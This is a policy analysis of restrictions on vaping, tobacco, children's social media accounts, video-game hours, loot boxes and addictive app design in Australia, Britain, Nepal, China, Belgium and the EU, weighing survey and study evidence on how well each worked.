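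Daily smoking in Australia fell from 8.3 per cent in 2022–23 to 5.6 per cent in 2025, although critics had warned that restricting vapes would push people back to cigarettes. Current vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds fell from 9.7 to 6.4 per cent. Medicine Today's *Despite claims smoking has made a comeback* argues that the pharmacy law is working.

Two facts weaken that conclusion. Vaping fell by about a third among Australian teenagers, but it fell by about as much between 2022 and 2024 among 15- and 16-year-olds in the United States, which had no pharmacy law. Also, most Australians who vape do not buy from pharmacies. Australia's Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner estimates that 95.7 per cent of vapes sold there are illegal, so the limits on flavour and strength cover fewer than one vape in twenty. Smokers could still switch to vapes, which may be why smoking did not rise, and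 Australia's experience therefore does not show what happens when vapes are hard to get.

British teenagers seem to vape slightly more than Australian ones. In surveys between 2023 and 2025, around 7 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds in Great Britain were current vapers, and the younger children in that range seldom vaped. Britain has also struggled to persuade adults that vapes are safer than cigarettes. In a survey published in July 2026 by the charity Action on Smoking and Health, 54 per cent of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

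### Australia's illegal cigarettes

The clearest drawback of the Australian approach is its illegal market. A typical legal pack of 20 cigarettes costs A$42.99, of which A$30.57 is tobacco tax. Chapman puts the price of an illegal pack at A$10 to A$15. The tax rose by 112 per cent between 2017 and 2025, according to Shepparton News.

Estimates of the illegal share vary widely. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, an opposition document by the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, lists official estimates of 25 per cent of tobacco in 2023–24 and 50 to 60 per cent in 2024–25. AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated from nicotine in wastewater that the illegal share of all nicotine, including vapes, rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 80 per cent in 2025. Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low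 in 2025* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of smokers in the national survey said they had recently used illegal tobacco, up from 10 per cent in 2019.

The Bureau also estimated that Australians consumed 40 per cent more nicotine in 2025 than in 2017, while the population grew by 14 per cent. This rise of about 23 per cent per person seems to contradict the fall in smoking. Chapman replies that surveys count users while wastewater tests measure amounts, so fewer people may be using more nicotine each. People may also be less willing to admit to buying illegal products. *Australia’s 5.8% Smoking Rate* (Gor, 2026) notes that a New South Wales survey found about 9 per cent smoking daily in 2025, well above the national survey's figure.

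According to Cancer Council Australia, the wastewater estimates are experimental and cannot tell cigarettes from vapes. This matters because a rise in nicotine from vapes would do much less damage than the same rise from cigarettes. An earlier study, *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia*, found that nicotine use between 2017 and 2023 was stable in major cities and falling elsewhere, although illegal tobacco rose from 1,350 to 3,400 tonnes. Smoking has most likely fallen in Australia, but perhaps by less than the national survey suggests.

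Illegal sales have also reduced public revenue. According to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, tobacco tax revenue peaked at about A$16 billion in 2019–20, and the government forecasts A$3.56 billion for 2026–27. In September 2026 the majority of a Senate committee called for freezing the tax and allowing wider legal sale of vapes. Labor and Greens senators disagreed.

A small cut in Australia's tobacco tax would probably not end the illegal trade, because even without the tax a legal pack would cost about A$12.40, roughly the current price of an illegal one. It might win back smokers willing to pay more to buy legally, but it would also make smoking cheaper for them. Britain also taxes cigarettes heavily, and its tax authority estimated in the first half of the 2020s that it was losing between a tenth and a fifth of the duty to illegal sales. High tax alone therefore does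 not explain Australia's problem. Easy access to legal vapes may have helped Britain, but so may differences in enforcement and in the gap between legal and illegal prices.

### A ban by year of birth

The Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026, adds a prohibition to Britain's policy of harm reduction. From 1 January 2027, according to the NHS, shops may not sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal cigarettes to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become. Adults who buy these products for them will also commit an offence. Local officers can fine or prosecute sellers.

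The oldest people covered by the British ban turn 18 on the day it begins, so nobody loses an existing right to buy cigarettes. The American alcohol ban of 1920 cut off millions of drinkers at once, and they became the bootleggers' customers. Most of the people first covered by the British ban will not have started smoking. Some 17-year-olds already smoke, so the ban will come too late to stop them from starting, but the NHS says that around 83 per cent of smokers start in their teens.

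The ban leaves vapes legal for adults, including those born after 2008, so people who want nicotine will have a legal, less harmful source. Since 29 October 2026 the Act has barred sales of all vapes and nicotine products to under-18s and banned free samples. The government plans to ban advertising of these products from June 2027, and the Act gives it powers to restrict flavours and packaging.

Bentley (2026) argues in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes* that such bans undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. The objection about freedom will grow stronger with time, since in 2047 a shopkeeper will have to refuse a 38-year-old and serve a 39-year-old. Illegal supply is also a real risk, and Australia shows how large it can become when illegal cigarettes are much cheaper than legal ones. But a young person who has never smoked has less reason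 to look for a dealer than a smoker who faces a sudden price rise.

There is little evidence from other countries so far. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it before it took effect. The Maldives began a ban by birth year in November 2025. Ireland is considering one, according to The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026), and campaigners want one in Canada.

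The British law will be easier to evaluate than most bans because researchers can compare people born late in 2008 with people born early in 2009, who should be alike except for the right to buy cigarettes. The comparison will probably understate the effect, because friends on either side of the cutoff will share cigarettes and habits. Any effect on smoking could appear within a few years, but most of the deaths the ban might prevent would be decades away.

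## Social media bans: Australia's minimum age of 16 and Nepal's national block

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. Three months earlier Nepal had blocked 26 platforms for people of all ages, but its government lifted the block within a week, after police had killed protesters. Australia's ban remains in force, but most children under 16 still use the platforms it covers.

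Unlike gin and cigarettes, social media is free, so a government cannot easily price users out. People also use it on their own phones, where no shopkeeper can check their age. But a few large companies supply nearly all of it, which should help enforcement, as it did when Parliament banned a small number of distillers from using grain in 1757.

### What the Australian law requires

The Australian parliament passed the minimum age law at the end of 2024 and gave companies a year to prepare. It covers services that let users interact and post material, but exempts messaging apps, online games and some other services. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, named nine platforms in *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age*: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, X and YouTube. The regulator later added Twitch. Companies must judge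 for themselves whether the law applies to them, and only a court can settle a dispute.

Companies must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from creating or keeping accounts. Parliament did not say which technology to use. Before the start date, eSafety advised companies to find and remove children's accounts, stop those children from rejoining, and offer a fair appeal to anyone removed by mistake. It also said that asking users for their age was not enough.

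A company that fails in this duty can be fined, at first up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents have no legal duties, according to eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026). The English gin act of 1736, by contrast, mostly punished poor street sellers and left the distillers alone.

Australia's law restricts accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube or read public pages without logging in. Just before the law began, 85.9 per cent of Australian children aged 10 to 15 had used one of the ten platforms in the past four weeks, but only 52.4 per cent had used one on which they held an account. About a third of children were therefore already using the platforms without their own account, and even perfect compliance would not have affected them. A child who loses an account mainly loses the ability to post, message friends and get a feed based on past viewing.

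### How platforms judge age, and how they get it wrong

Age assurance is any method a service uses to judge whether a user is old enough. The weakest method is to ask for a date of birth. A stronger one is to estimate age, usually from a selfie and sometimes from a voice recording. The strongest is to check an official identity document, but users must then hand over sensitive information, and many young people do not have one.

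Age estimates from faces are least useful near the age limit, where enforcement most depends on them. As an invented example, suppose a program's estimates vary around a person's true age with a standard deviation of two years, and a platform accepts anyone estimated to be 16 or over. It would let in about 31 per cent of people who have just turned 15 and turn away about 31 per cent of those who have just turned 17. If the platform required an estimate of 18 or over, only about 7 per cent of the 15-year-olds would get in, but 69 per cent of the 17-year-olds would be turned away and have to prove their age another way.

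Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* reports that one app used a checking service that let children redo the scan 24 times a day. If the guesses were independent, a 15-year-old facing the higher pass mark of 18 would have about an 81 per cent chance of passing at least once in 24 attempts. Guesses about the same face are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but a child can change the lighting, put on make-up or use an older person's face.

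In The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), a girl called Clemmie says Instagram removed her, then let her back in after she scanned her mother's identity document. The platform presumably now treats her as a 53-year-old. A child with a false adult age probably loses the protections that platforms give teenagers, much as someone who buys illicit drink loses the protection of quality rules.

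### The evidence on harm

The Australian government presented the law as a way to protect children from online bullying, harmful content and feeds designed to hold their attention. It could cite many studies linking heavy use to anxiety, depression and poor sleep. One Australian study found that teenagers who had used social media, or had started younger, reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Most of the teenagers in the study also said they intended to keep using social media after the ban, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*.

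Most of this evidence is correlational. Social media may make teenagers anxious, but anxious teenagers may also spend more time on it, and trouble at home or school could cause both. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, note that the links are often weak and depend on the child, the content and how the child uses it. Hannah Jarman, a Deakin University researcher who was sceptical of the law, told the news agency AAP that there was no strong evidence of great harm to many people.

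Supporters can reply that parliament did not need proof of harm. The US Surgeon General's office had concluded that there was too little evidence to call social media safe enough for children, and a precautionary policy requires evidence that a product is safe. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the risk while the evidence is poor. But the weaker the evidence of harm, the harder it is to justify a ban that reduces children's contact with friends.

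### What happened to accounts and use

eSafety surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law began and again in March and April 2026. The table gives the main results from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which it published in July.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
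| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used social media without a parent's knowledge (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Three months after the law, the share of children with an account had fallen by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms had fallen much less. About 13 in every 100 children no longer had an account, but ten of those 13 still used the platforms without one, and only about three had stopped using them.

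The figure of 81.5 per cent, which newspapers quoted as evidence of failure, makes the law look weaker than it is because it includes children who watched YouTube without logging in, which the law allows. YouTube was the most popular platform, used by 73.6 per cent of children, compared with 34.6 per cent for TikTok. Parliament tried to ban accounts, so the share of children with an account is a fairer measure. That share was still about 42 per cent.

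The survey has no comparison group. The children were a few months older at the second interview, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the fall may understate the law's effect. But some children may have concealed their accounts because they now knew they should not have them, in which case the fall would overstate the effect.

Most of the accounts stayed open because platforms did little to find them. Among children who still had one, 50.2 per cent said that a platform had not yet asked them to prove their age, 37.1 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2 per cent said that an age check had got their age wrong. (Children could give more than one reason.) Deliberate evasion was less common. About 12 per cent had used tricks such as make-up or someone else's document, 10.9 per cent had help from a parent, and 7.4 per cent had used a virtual private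 network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

### The University of Newcastle study

A study by Barnes and colleagues, led by researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, appeared in the medical journal BMJ in June 2026. The researchers surveyed 436 people aged from 12 to just under 17 before the law began and reached 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. About two-thirds of these users had encountered an age check. This is consistent with eSafety's finding that half of the remaining account holders had not had to prove their age, because the most common check only asked how old they were.

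Daily social media use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, going from 51 to 49 per cent. It fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over.

To estimate the law's own effect, Barnes and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of an age limit. If the law worked, daily use should jump at the 16th birthday. They found no clear jump. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83.

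An interval that wide rules out almost no plausible effect. The test on daily use included only 87 people, 49 below the age limit and 38 above it, because the others were too far from 16. Barnes and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 points, so they would have missed a reduction of 5 or 10 points. They acknowledge that the study was too small. Sixteen is also the age at which Australians can start learning to drive, and the age of consent in most states, so other changes in teenagers' lives could affect the comparison.

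A cruder calculation from the same figures makes the law look slightly more effective. Daily use fell by 9 points among those aged 14 and 15 and rose by 9 points among those aged 16 and over, whom the law does not cover, so the difference-in-differences estimate is an 18-point reduction. The same calculation for daily use of the restricted platforms alone, where the effect ought to be larger, gives a reduction of only 8 points. This mismatch suggests that chance accounts for much of both numbers.

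A third survey, by Jarman, had similar results. More than nine in ten of the 12- to 17-year-olds she surveyed in the first eight months reported no change in their social media use, though her sample included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the ban does not cover. Together, the three surveys suggest that the law closed a meaningful number of accounts in its first months but reduced use only a little.

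### Where the children went

Children used messaging services and online games more often after the law began, and girls accounted for the increase in messaging. More children also used Pinterest and the photo-sharing app BeReal, with the share using BeReal rising from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent. Use of some restricted platforms also grew, including Reddit, where the share rose from 6.1 to 9.4 per cent.

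eSafety warns that these may be ordinary changes in children's habits. Its earlier check on app downloads shows the difficulty. In a briefing for the minister, eSafety (2026) reported that downloads of most of the big restricted apps surged for a week or two after 10 December and then fell back. Some children were probably reinstalling apps to open new accounts, but download figures do not show a user's age.

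eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions, which were obvious substitutes for social media for those who were lonely or bored. In the Newcastle study, more young people thought their time with AI companions had fallen than thought it had risen. Neither result shows what would happen under a well-enforced ban, because most children had not lost anything they needed to replace.

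The clearest unwelcome change was a rise, from about a quarter to a third, in the share of child users whose parents did not know they used social media. The rise occurred only among girls and among children aged 10 to 12. Some parents may have assumed that the law was keeping their children off social media. A child who hides an account is probably also less likely to tell a parent about bullying or a threatening stranger. In terms of the formula for total harm, the law may have slightly reduced the number of users while increasing the harm per hour of use.

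Some findings were encouraging for supporters of the minimum age. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Many children join a platform mainly because their friends are on it, so a child is left out if only their family refuses. A rule that covers everyone could prevent this. So far, beliefs have changed more than behaviour. About 65 per cent of children said that the restrictions had no impact on them, and eSafety found little change in their wellbeing.

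### Account removals and penalties

The government has often quoted the number of accounts that companies removed. Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* reports about 4.7 million removals by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 more by the start of March. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the plan for another evaluation, estimates that the law would affect about 1.19 million young people. That is roughly four removed accounts for each of them, yet only 34.7 per cent of the account holders in eSafety's survey said they had lost one. Many of the removed accounts were probably duplicates or had been abandoned. eSafety stresses that the count does not prove that a company has obeyed the law.

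Enforcement began slowly. On 31 March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, said it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). In June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety demand internal documents, including from firms that supply age checks (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that Australia would sue over all five platforms, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants* (2026).

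The first penalty came on 9 December 2026, a day before the law's first anniversary. The Queenslander's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026) reports that eSafety fined TikTok A$364,000 for allegedly failing to hand over documents. No company paid a penalty in the first year for letting a child keep an account. By the time of the fine, the maximum penalty for failing to keep children out had reached A$109.2 million, about 300 times what TikTok was fined. On the same day, eSafety reported that nearly 30 per cent of children had lost an account because of the law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed 1.5 million accounts by the end of November.

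### A bad law or bad compliance

The government blames the companies. eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) quotes Wells as saying that "big tech is failing to obey the laws". CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government accuses them of deliberately complying slowly to discourage other countries from adopting similar bans. The companies have a motive, since they opposed the law and its success in Australia would encourage larger markets to copy it. The survey evidence also fits the accusation, because a company trying hard to comply would at least have asked its young users to prove their age.

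But slow compliance can have more ordinary causes. Parliament left "reasonable steps" vague, age estimates are unreliable near 16, and a company that removes 17-year-olds by mistake loses users it may lawfully keep. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, concluded from the BMJ study and others that a simple ban is ineffective. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody has yet observed this ban under strict enforcement. Amrit Kaur Purba, whose BMJ commentary appears in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, makes the narrower point that passing a restriction is different from enforcing it.

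Officials also compare the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink before the legal age, and few people conclude that shops should sell alcohol to children. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who expects a ban to stop all use, but it is less helpful as evidence that this ban works, since a drinking age is worth having only if it reduces drinking.

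The best argument for patience is that the law may do more to stop children under about 8 from ever starting than to remove teenagers whose friends are already online, as Barnes and colleagues suggest. Britain's birth-year ban on tobacco rests on similar reasoning. However, Australia's early figures are not encouraging. About 5 per cent of all the children in eSafety's survey had no account before the law began but had one three months later. That is roughly one in ten of those who had no account beforehand, although a few may have returned to an old one. If platforms keep letting new children join, the younger generation will not be much different from the present one.

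Several kinds of data would help to settle the question:

- **Phone records of use.** Children may misreport their own use, and eSafety plans to track some participants' smartphones directly.
- **Larger samples near the age limit.** Barnes and colleagues recommend recruiting many more people aged 14 to 18. They planned a second follow-up for December 2026.
- **A comparison country.** The best would be a similar country without such a law, with surveys that ask children the same questions over the same months.
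- **Young children followed into their teens.** A child who was 8 when the law began will not turn 13 until around 2030, so no study can test the strongest argument for the law soon.
- **Results after strict enforcement.** If fines or lawsuits force platforms to check ages properly and use still does not fall, the companies' slowness will no longer be a good explanation.

eSafety's own surveys will run until late 2027, and the government must begin an independent review within two years of the law's start. Researchers should measure harm as well as accounts, for example through hospital records and reports of bullying. Even a large fall in use would not show that children were better off.

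### Age checks on American adult websites

The platforms warn that a ban could push teenagers towards unregulated parts of the internet. There is no way to tell from Australia's ban yet because so few teenagers have had to leave. American laws on pornography offer a better test. Louisiana began to require adult websites to check visitors' ages in January 2023, and many other states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors in most of these states, while some of its rivals ignored the laws.

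In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues used Google search data to study the effects of state age-verification laws. For each state with a law, they combined states without one into a weighted average whose searches had followed the same path before the law began. They used this average, called a synthetic control, to estimate what would have happened without the law. They published their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices of method to check that the result did not depend on any one of them.

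Searches for the largest complying site fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest non-complying site rose by 48.1 per cent and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6 per cent. Much of the audience seems to have moved to companies that ignored the law, and others looked for a way round it. The law therefore benefited a company that ignored it at the expense of one that complied.

The two percentages do not cancel out, because they start from different bases. If, hypothetically, the complying site had 100 searches before the law and its rival had 60, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain about 29, so total searches would still fall. The study also counts searches rather than visits and cannot separate children from adults, so most of the people who moved may have been adults who did not want to show identification or could no longer reach the site at all. Barnes and colleagues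 cite evidence from Britain that visits to pornographic sites fell by 30 to 50 per cent after age checks began, but VPN subscriptions also surged, and a visitor with a VPN no longer counts as British.

This kind of movement should be harder on social media, because a teenager who leaves Snapchat for an obscure app has to persuade friends to come too, while a pornographic site is nearly as useful to a visitor whether or not anyone else uses it. But friends can move as a group, and messaging apps already connect most of them. Australia allows eSafety to act against any platform that becomes popular, though small foreign services may not be deterred by an Australian fine.

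### Countries that followed

Other governments did not wait for the Australian results. Barnes and colleagues list the following:

| Country | Minimum age | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 16 | Government announced in November 2025 a ban planned for 2026 |
| France | 15, with provisions for parental consent | National Assembly passed a bill in January 2026 |
| Slovenia | 15 | Government was preparing a law in February 2026 |
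| Poland | 15 | Ruling party announced a plan in February 2026 |
| Britain | 16 | Government announced a ban in June 2026 |

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye to the countries that have moved towards similar laws. If some of these governments enforce their laws more strictly than Australia has, the results could help show whether the ban's limited impact is due to the policy itself or to weak enforcement.

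### Nepal's block

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because their owners had missed a deadline to register with the communications ministry. TikTok and Viber had registered and stayed available. Ministers said registration would help them deal with fake accounts, hate speech and fraud, while critics saw it as an attempt at censorship. The government used the block to punish companies for not registering, rather than to end social media use, but for most users the effect was much the same as a ban.

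People immediately looked for ways round the block. The VPN company Proton reported that sign-ups from Nepal had risen by several thousand per cent, though from a small base. The block also affected families who relied on WhatsApp and Messenger to speak to relatives abroad, where millions of Nepalis work, and small businesses that sold goods through Facebook.

On 8 September thousands of young people marched towards parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the block that night. The next day crowds set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

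The block triggered the protests, but it was probably not their main cause. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption, the lack of jobs and a small group of ageing politicians who took turns in power. In the weeks before, videos contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children with the poverty of ordinary families had spread widely, many of them on TikTok. The protesters' demands covered corruption as well as the block. Their anger grew even after the government restored the platforms, which suggests that they wanted more than access, although by then they were also protesting against the killings.

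Nepal had already banned TikTok for nine months from November 2023 without a comparable revolt. That ban covered one app, so people could move to others, whereas the 2025 block closed most of the alternatives at once and came when public anger was high. Many of the protesters in Kathmandu wanted a different government, while the London crowds who attacked gin informers in the 1730s were mostly resisting the Gin Act itself.

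Nepal's block ended too soon to show whether less social media would have made Nepalis safer or happier, but it does show how much a general ban can harm a government that has lost public trust. Australia's law has prompted two High Court challenges but no riots. Adults keep their accounts, children face no punishment, and about two-thirds of parents support the restrictions. Most of the children covered by the law say little has changed.

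## Limits on hours and design: video games and social media feeds

Australia tries to keep children under 16 off social media accounts. A government can instead let people keep using a product but limit their hours, which is a form of exposure regulation, or limit the product's features, which is a form of quality regulation. South Korea and China limited the hours that children could play video games, and Belgium banned a feature that earns game companies a lot of money. European and American lawmakers now want to apply both kinds of rule to social media.

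### South Korea's midnight cut-off

In November 2011 South Korea began barring children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, a medical review, reports that the system disconnected them at midnight and gives suicides and internet crime as reasons for the law. Supporters also hoped that teenagers would sleep more.

The most widely quoted estimate is that the law added about a minute and a half to the average night's sleep. Younger teenagers spent a little less time online in the first year, but then their time online rose again. An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If only one teenager in twenty had been playing after midnight, each of those players could have gained half an hour of sleep, but the estimate does not show whether this happened.

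Children could easily get round the law. It covered computer games but left out most mobile games, just as teenagers were moving to phones. A child could also log in with a parent's identity number. The law also affected children who never played at night. Minecraft, a building game popular with children, became adults-only in South Korea in 2021 because Microsoft moved it to an account system that admitted only adults there. The government abolished the law at the start of 2022 and left families to ask game companies for limits on a child's hours.

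### China's playtime limits

China went further. From November 2019 it limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays. In August 2021 it cut this to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, so the allowance in an ordinary week fell from ten and a half hours to three.

The best-known test of the 2019 rule is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, by Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023). They used anonymous records from Unity, an American company whose software many game makers use. The records run from mid-August 2019 to mid-January 2020 and cover 7.04 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion Chinese profiles, according to Shen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post. Zendle and colleagues counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on at least six days of the week.

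After the rule began, accounts became 1.14 times more likely to play heavily in a given week (95 per cent confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than a factor of two as unimportant, so they did not read this as a real increase. They also found no reduction after the stricter rule of 2021.

The study is good evidence that heavy play did not collapse, but it has several limits:

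- **No ages.** The records do not separate children from adults, and the rule covered only children. Suppose that children made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule stopped half of them. Heavy play overall would then fall by only a tenth.
- **No comparison group.** Something else may have raised heavy play in those months. In the same example, adults' heavy play would have had to rise by 30 per cent to produce the increase in the data. That is possible, but it is a large change for a few months.
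- **A high threshold.** A child who cut down from three hours a day to an hour and a half would have obeyed the rule without changing the count of heavy players.
- **Many profiles per person.** China has about 1.4 billion people, so many players must have had several profiles. The average profile recorded less than three hours of play in five months. Someone who played several games for a long time each day might not count as heavy in any of them.
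- **Early data.** The main analysis ends about ten weeks after the rule began, before China had connected games to a national identity system.

Tencent, China's largest games company, reported a very different result. It said that under-18s accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, the first full month of the stricter rule, compared with 6.4 per cent a year earlier. But Tencent could count only the children it had identified, and it had a strong incentive to show the government that it was complying. A child who played on a grandparent's account would have counted as an adult. Both results could be right if many children stopped playing on their own accounts and some of them switched to someone else's.

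### Belgium's ban on loot boxes

A loot box is a package that a player buys in a game without knowing whether it holds a rare character, say, or something worthless. People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more problems with gambling, although this does not show which causes which. Chance-based features earned game companies about $23 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing*.

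In 2018 Belgium's Gaming Commission announced that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them, as Xiao explains in *Breaking Ban*. The games themselves stayed legal. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, and Activision Blizzard kept one game out of the country.

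Xiao then checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. Xiao's summary, *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (2023), reports that 82 of them still sold loot boxes for real money. PCGamesN dates the count to May 2022, four years after the announcement. Reviewers had accepted the plan before Xiao collected the data, so Xiao could not have adjusted the method to get a striking result. A similar count in Britain, which had no ban, had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 games.

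The ban also hurt companies that obeyed it. 80 Level, a games industry site, reports Xiao's concern that games with loot boxes replaced those that law-abiding companies had withdrawn, and that parents gained a false sense of security. Four-fifths of the top-earning games rated suitable for 12-year-olds had loot boxes. American age checks on pornography also favoured sites that ignored the law.

Xiao counted games rather than purchases, so the ban may still have reduced spending by people who played the games of companies that complied. But it failed to remove loot boxes from the market, even though enforcement should have been much easier than under the gin act of 1736, because Belgian officials could have checked the app store's list of best-earning games. Belgium's justice minister accepted Xiao's findings. Without enforcement, a rule about design fails in the same way as a ban.

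Little seems to have changed since. In March 2025 a member of the Flemish parliament asked about illegal loot-box games that companies were advertising to Belgians on social media. Xiao's research on these adverts prompted the question, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. A Belgian court also referred a case against Apple to the EU's highest court, but the two sides settled before the EU court could rule.

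### What lawmakers call addictive design

Social media companies mostly earn money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. Lawmakers use the term "addictive design" for features that they think keep people using an app for longer than they intended:

- **Endless scroll** loads new posts as the user nears the bottom of the screen, so the feed has no natural end.
- **Autoplay** starts the next video unless the user stops it.
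- **Personalised recommendations** choose posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention, based on what that person has watched, liked or lingered over.
- **Notifications** bring people back to an app they have closed, sometimes at night.

In the formula for total harm, the first two mainly affect how many hours each person spends on the app, while recommendations may also affect the harm done by each hour. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how a person who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more of them, which officials call a rabbit hole. Each video may be harmless alone, but a long run may hurt someone who is already unhappy.

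### The European cases

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not ban any of these features. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, has made several preliminary findings, none of which is a final decision.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
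| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 29 April | Instagram and Facebook | Age checks for under-13s |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes |

In its case against Meta, the European Commission argues that Instagram's time limits for teenagers are too easy to dismiss and do not meaningfully reduce use. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less focused on holding attention. It also says parental controls work only for parents who have the time and skill to use them.

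Internal TikTok documents made public in an American lawsuit support the point about time limits. TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use, and their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out a similar weakness in how TikTok judges its safeguards. TikTok uses software to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row. It cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is moderate. But the videos that make up a rabbit hole usually break no rule, so counting removals cannot show whether the software works. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by what they achieve.

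TikTok rejects both the November and February findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". Some lawyers have doubts too. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality of the finding against Meta.

The maximum fine under the DSA is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide sales. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be about $11 billion, roughly 150 times the highest penalty under Australia's age limit. The DSA has already changed one design. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that let European users watch videos to earn points they could exchange for rewards, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding.

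### Two European proposals

The Commission also wants rules that name the features directly, so it would not have to argue about risk in each case. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that "addictive design" appears in the operative text of EU legislation for the first time in two proposals from autumn 2026. Neither proposal is law yet.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, combines age limits with design rules. Children could open their own accounts from 15. Those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" that a parent manages, with few contacts and a limit of one hour a day (Stanciuc, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, 2026). For everyone under 18, the act would ban endless scroll without stopping points, notifications during sleeping hours and feeds that rely on tracking. Companies would have to show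 that their services are safe for minors.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November, covers adults as well. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users switch off features likely to encourage compulsive use. The act would also ban paid loot boxes for under-18s and make sellers disclose the odds to adults. Disclosure may achieve little by itself, since game companies have often ignored existing rules on publishing odds.

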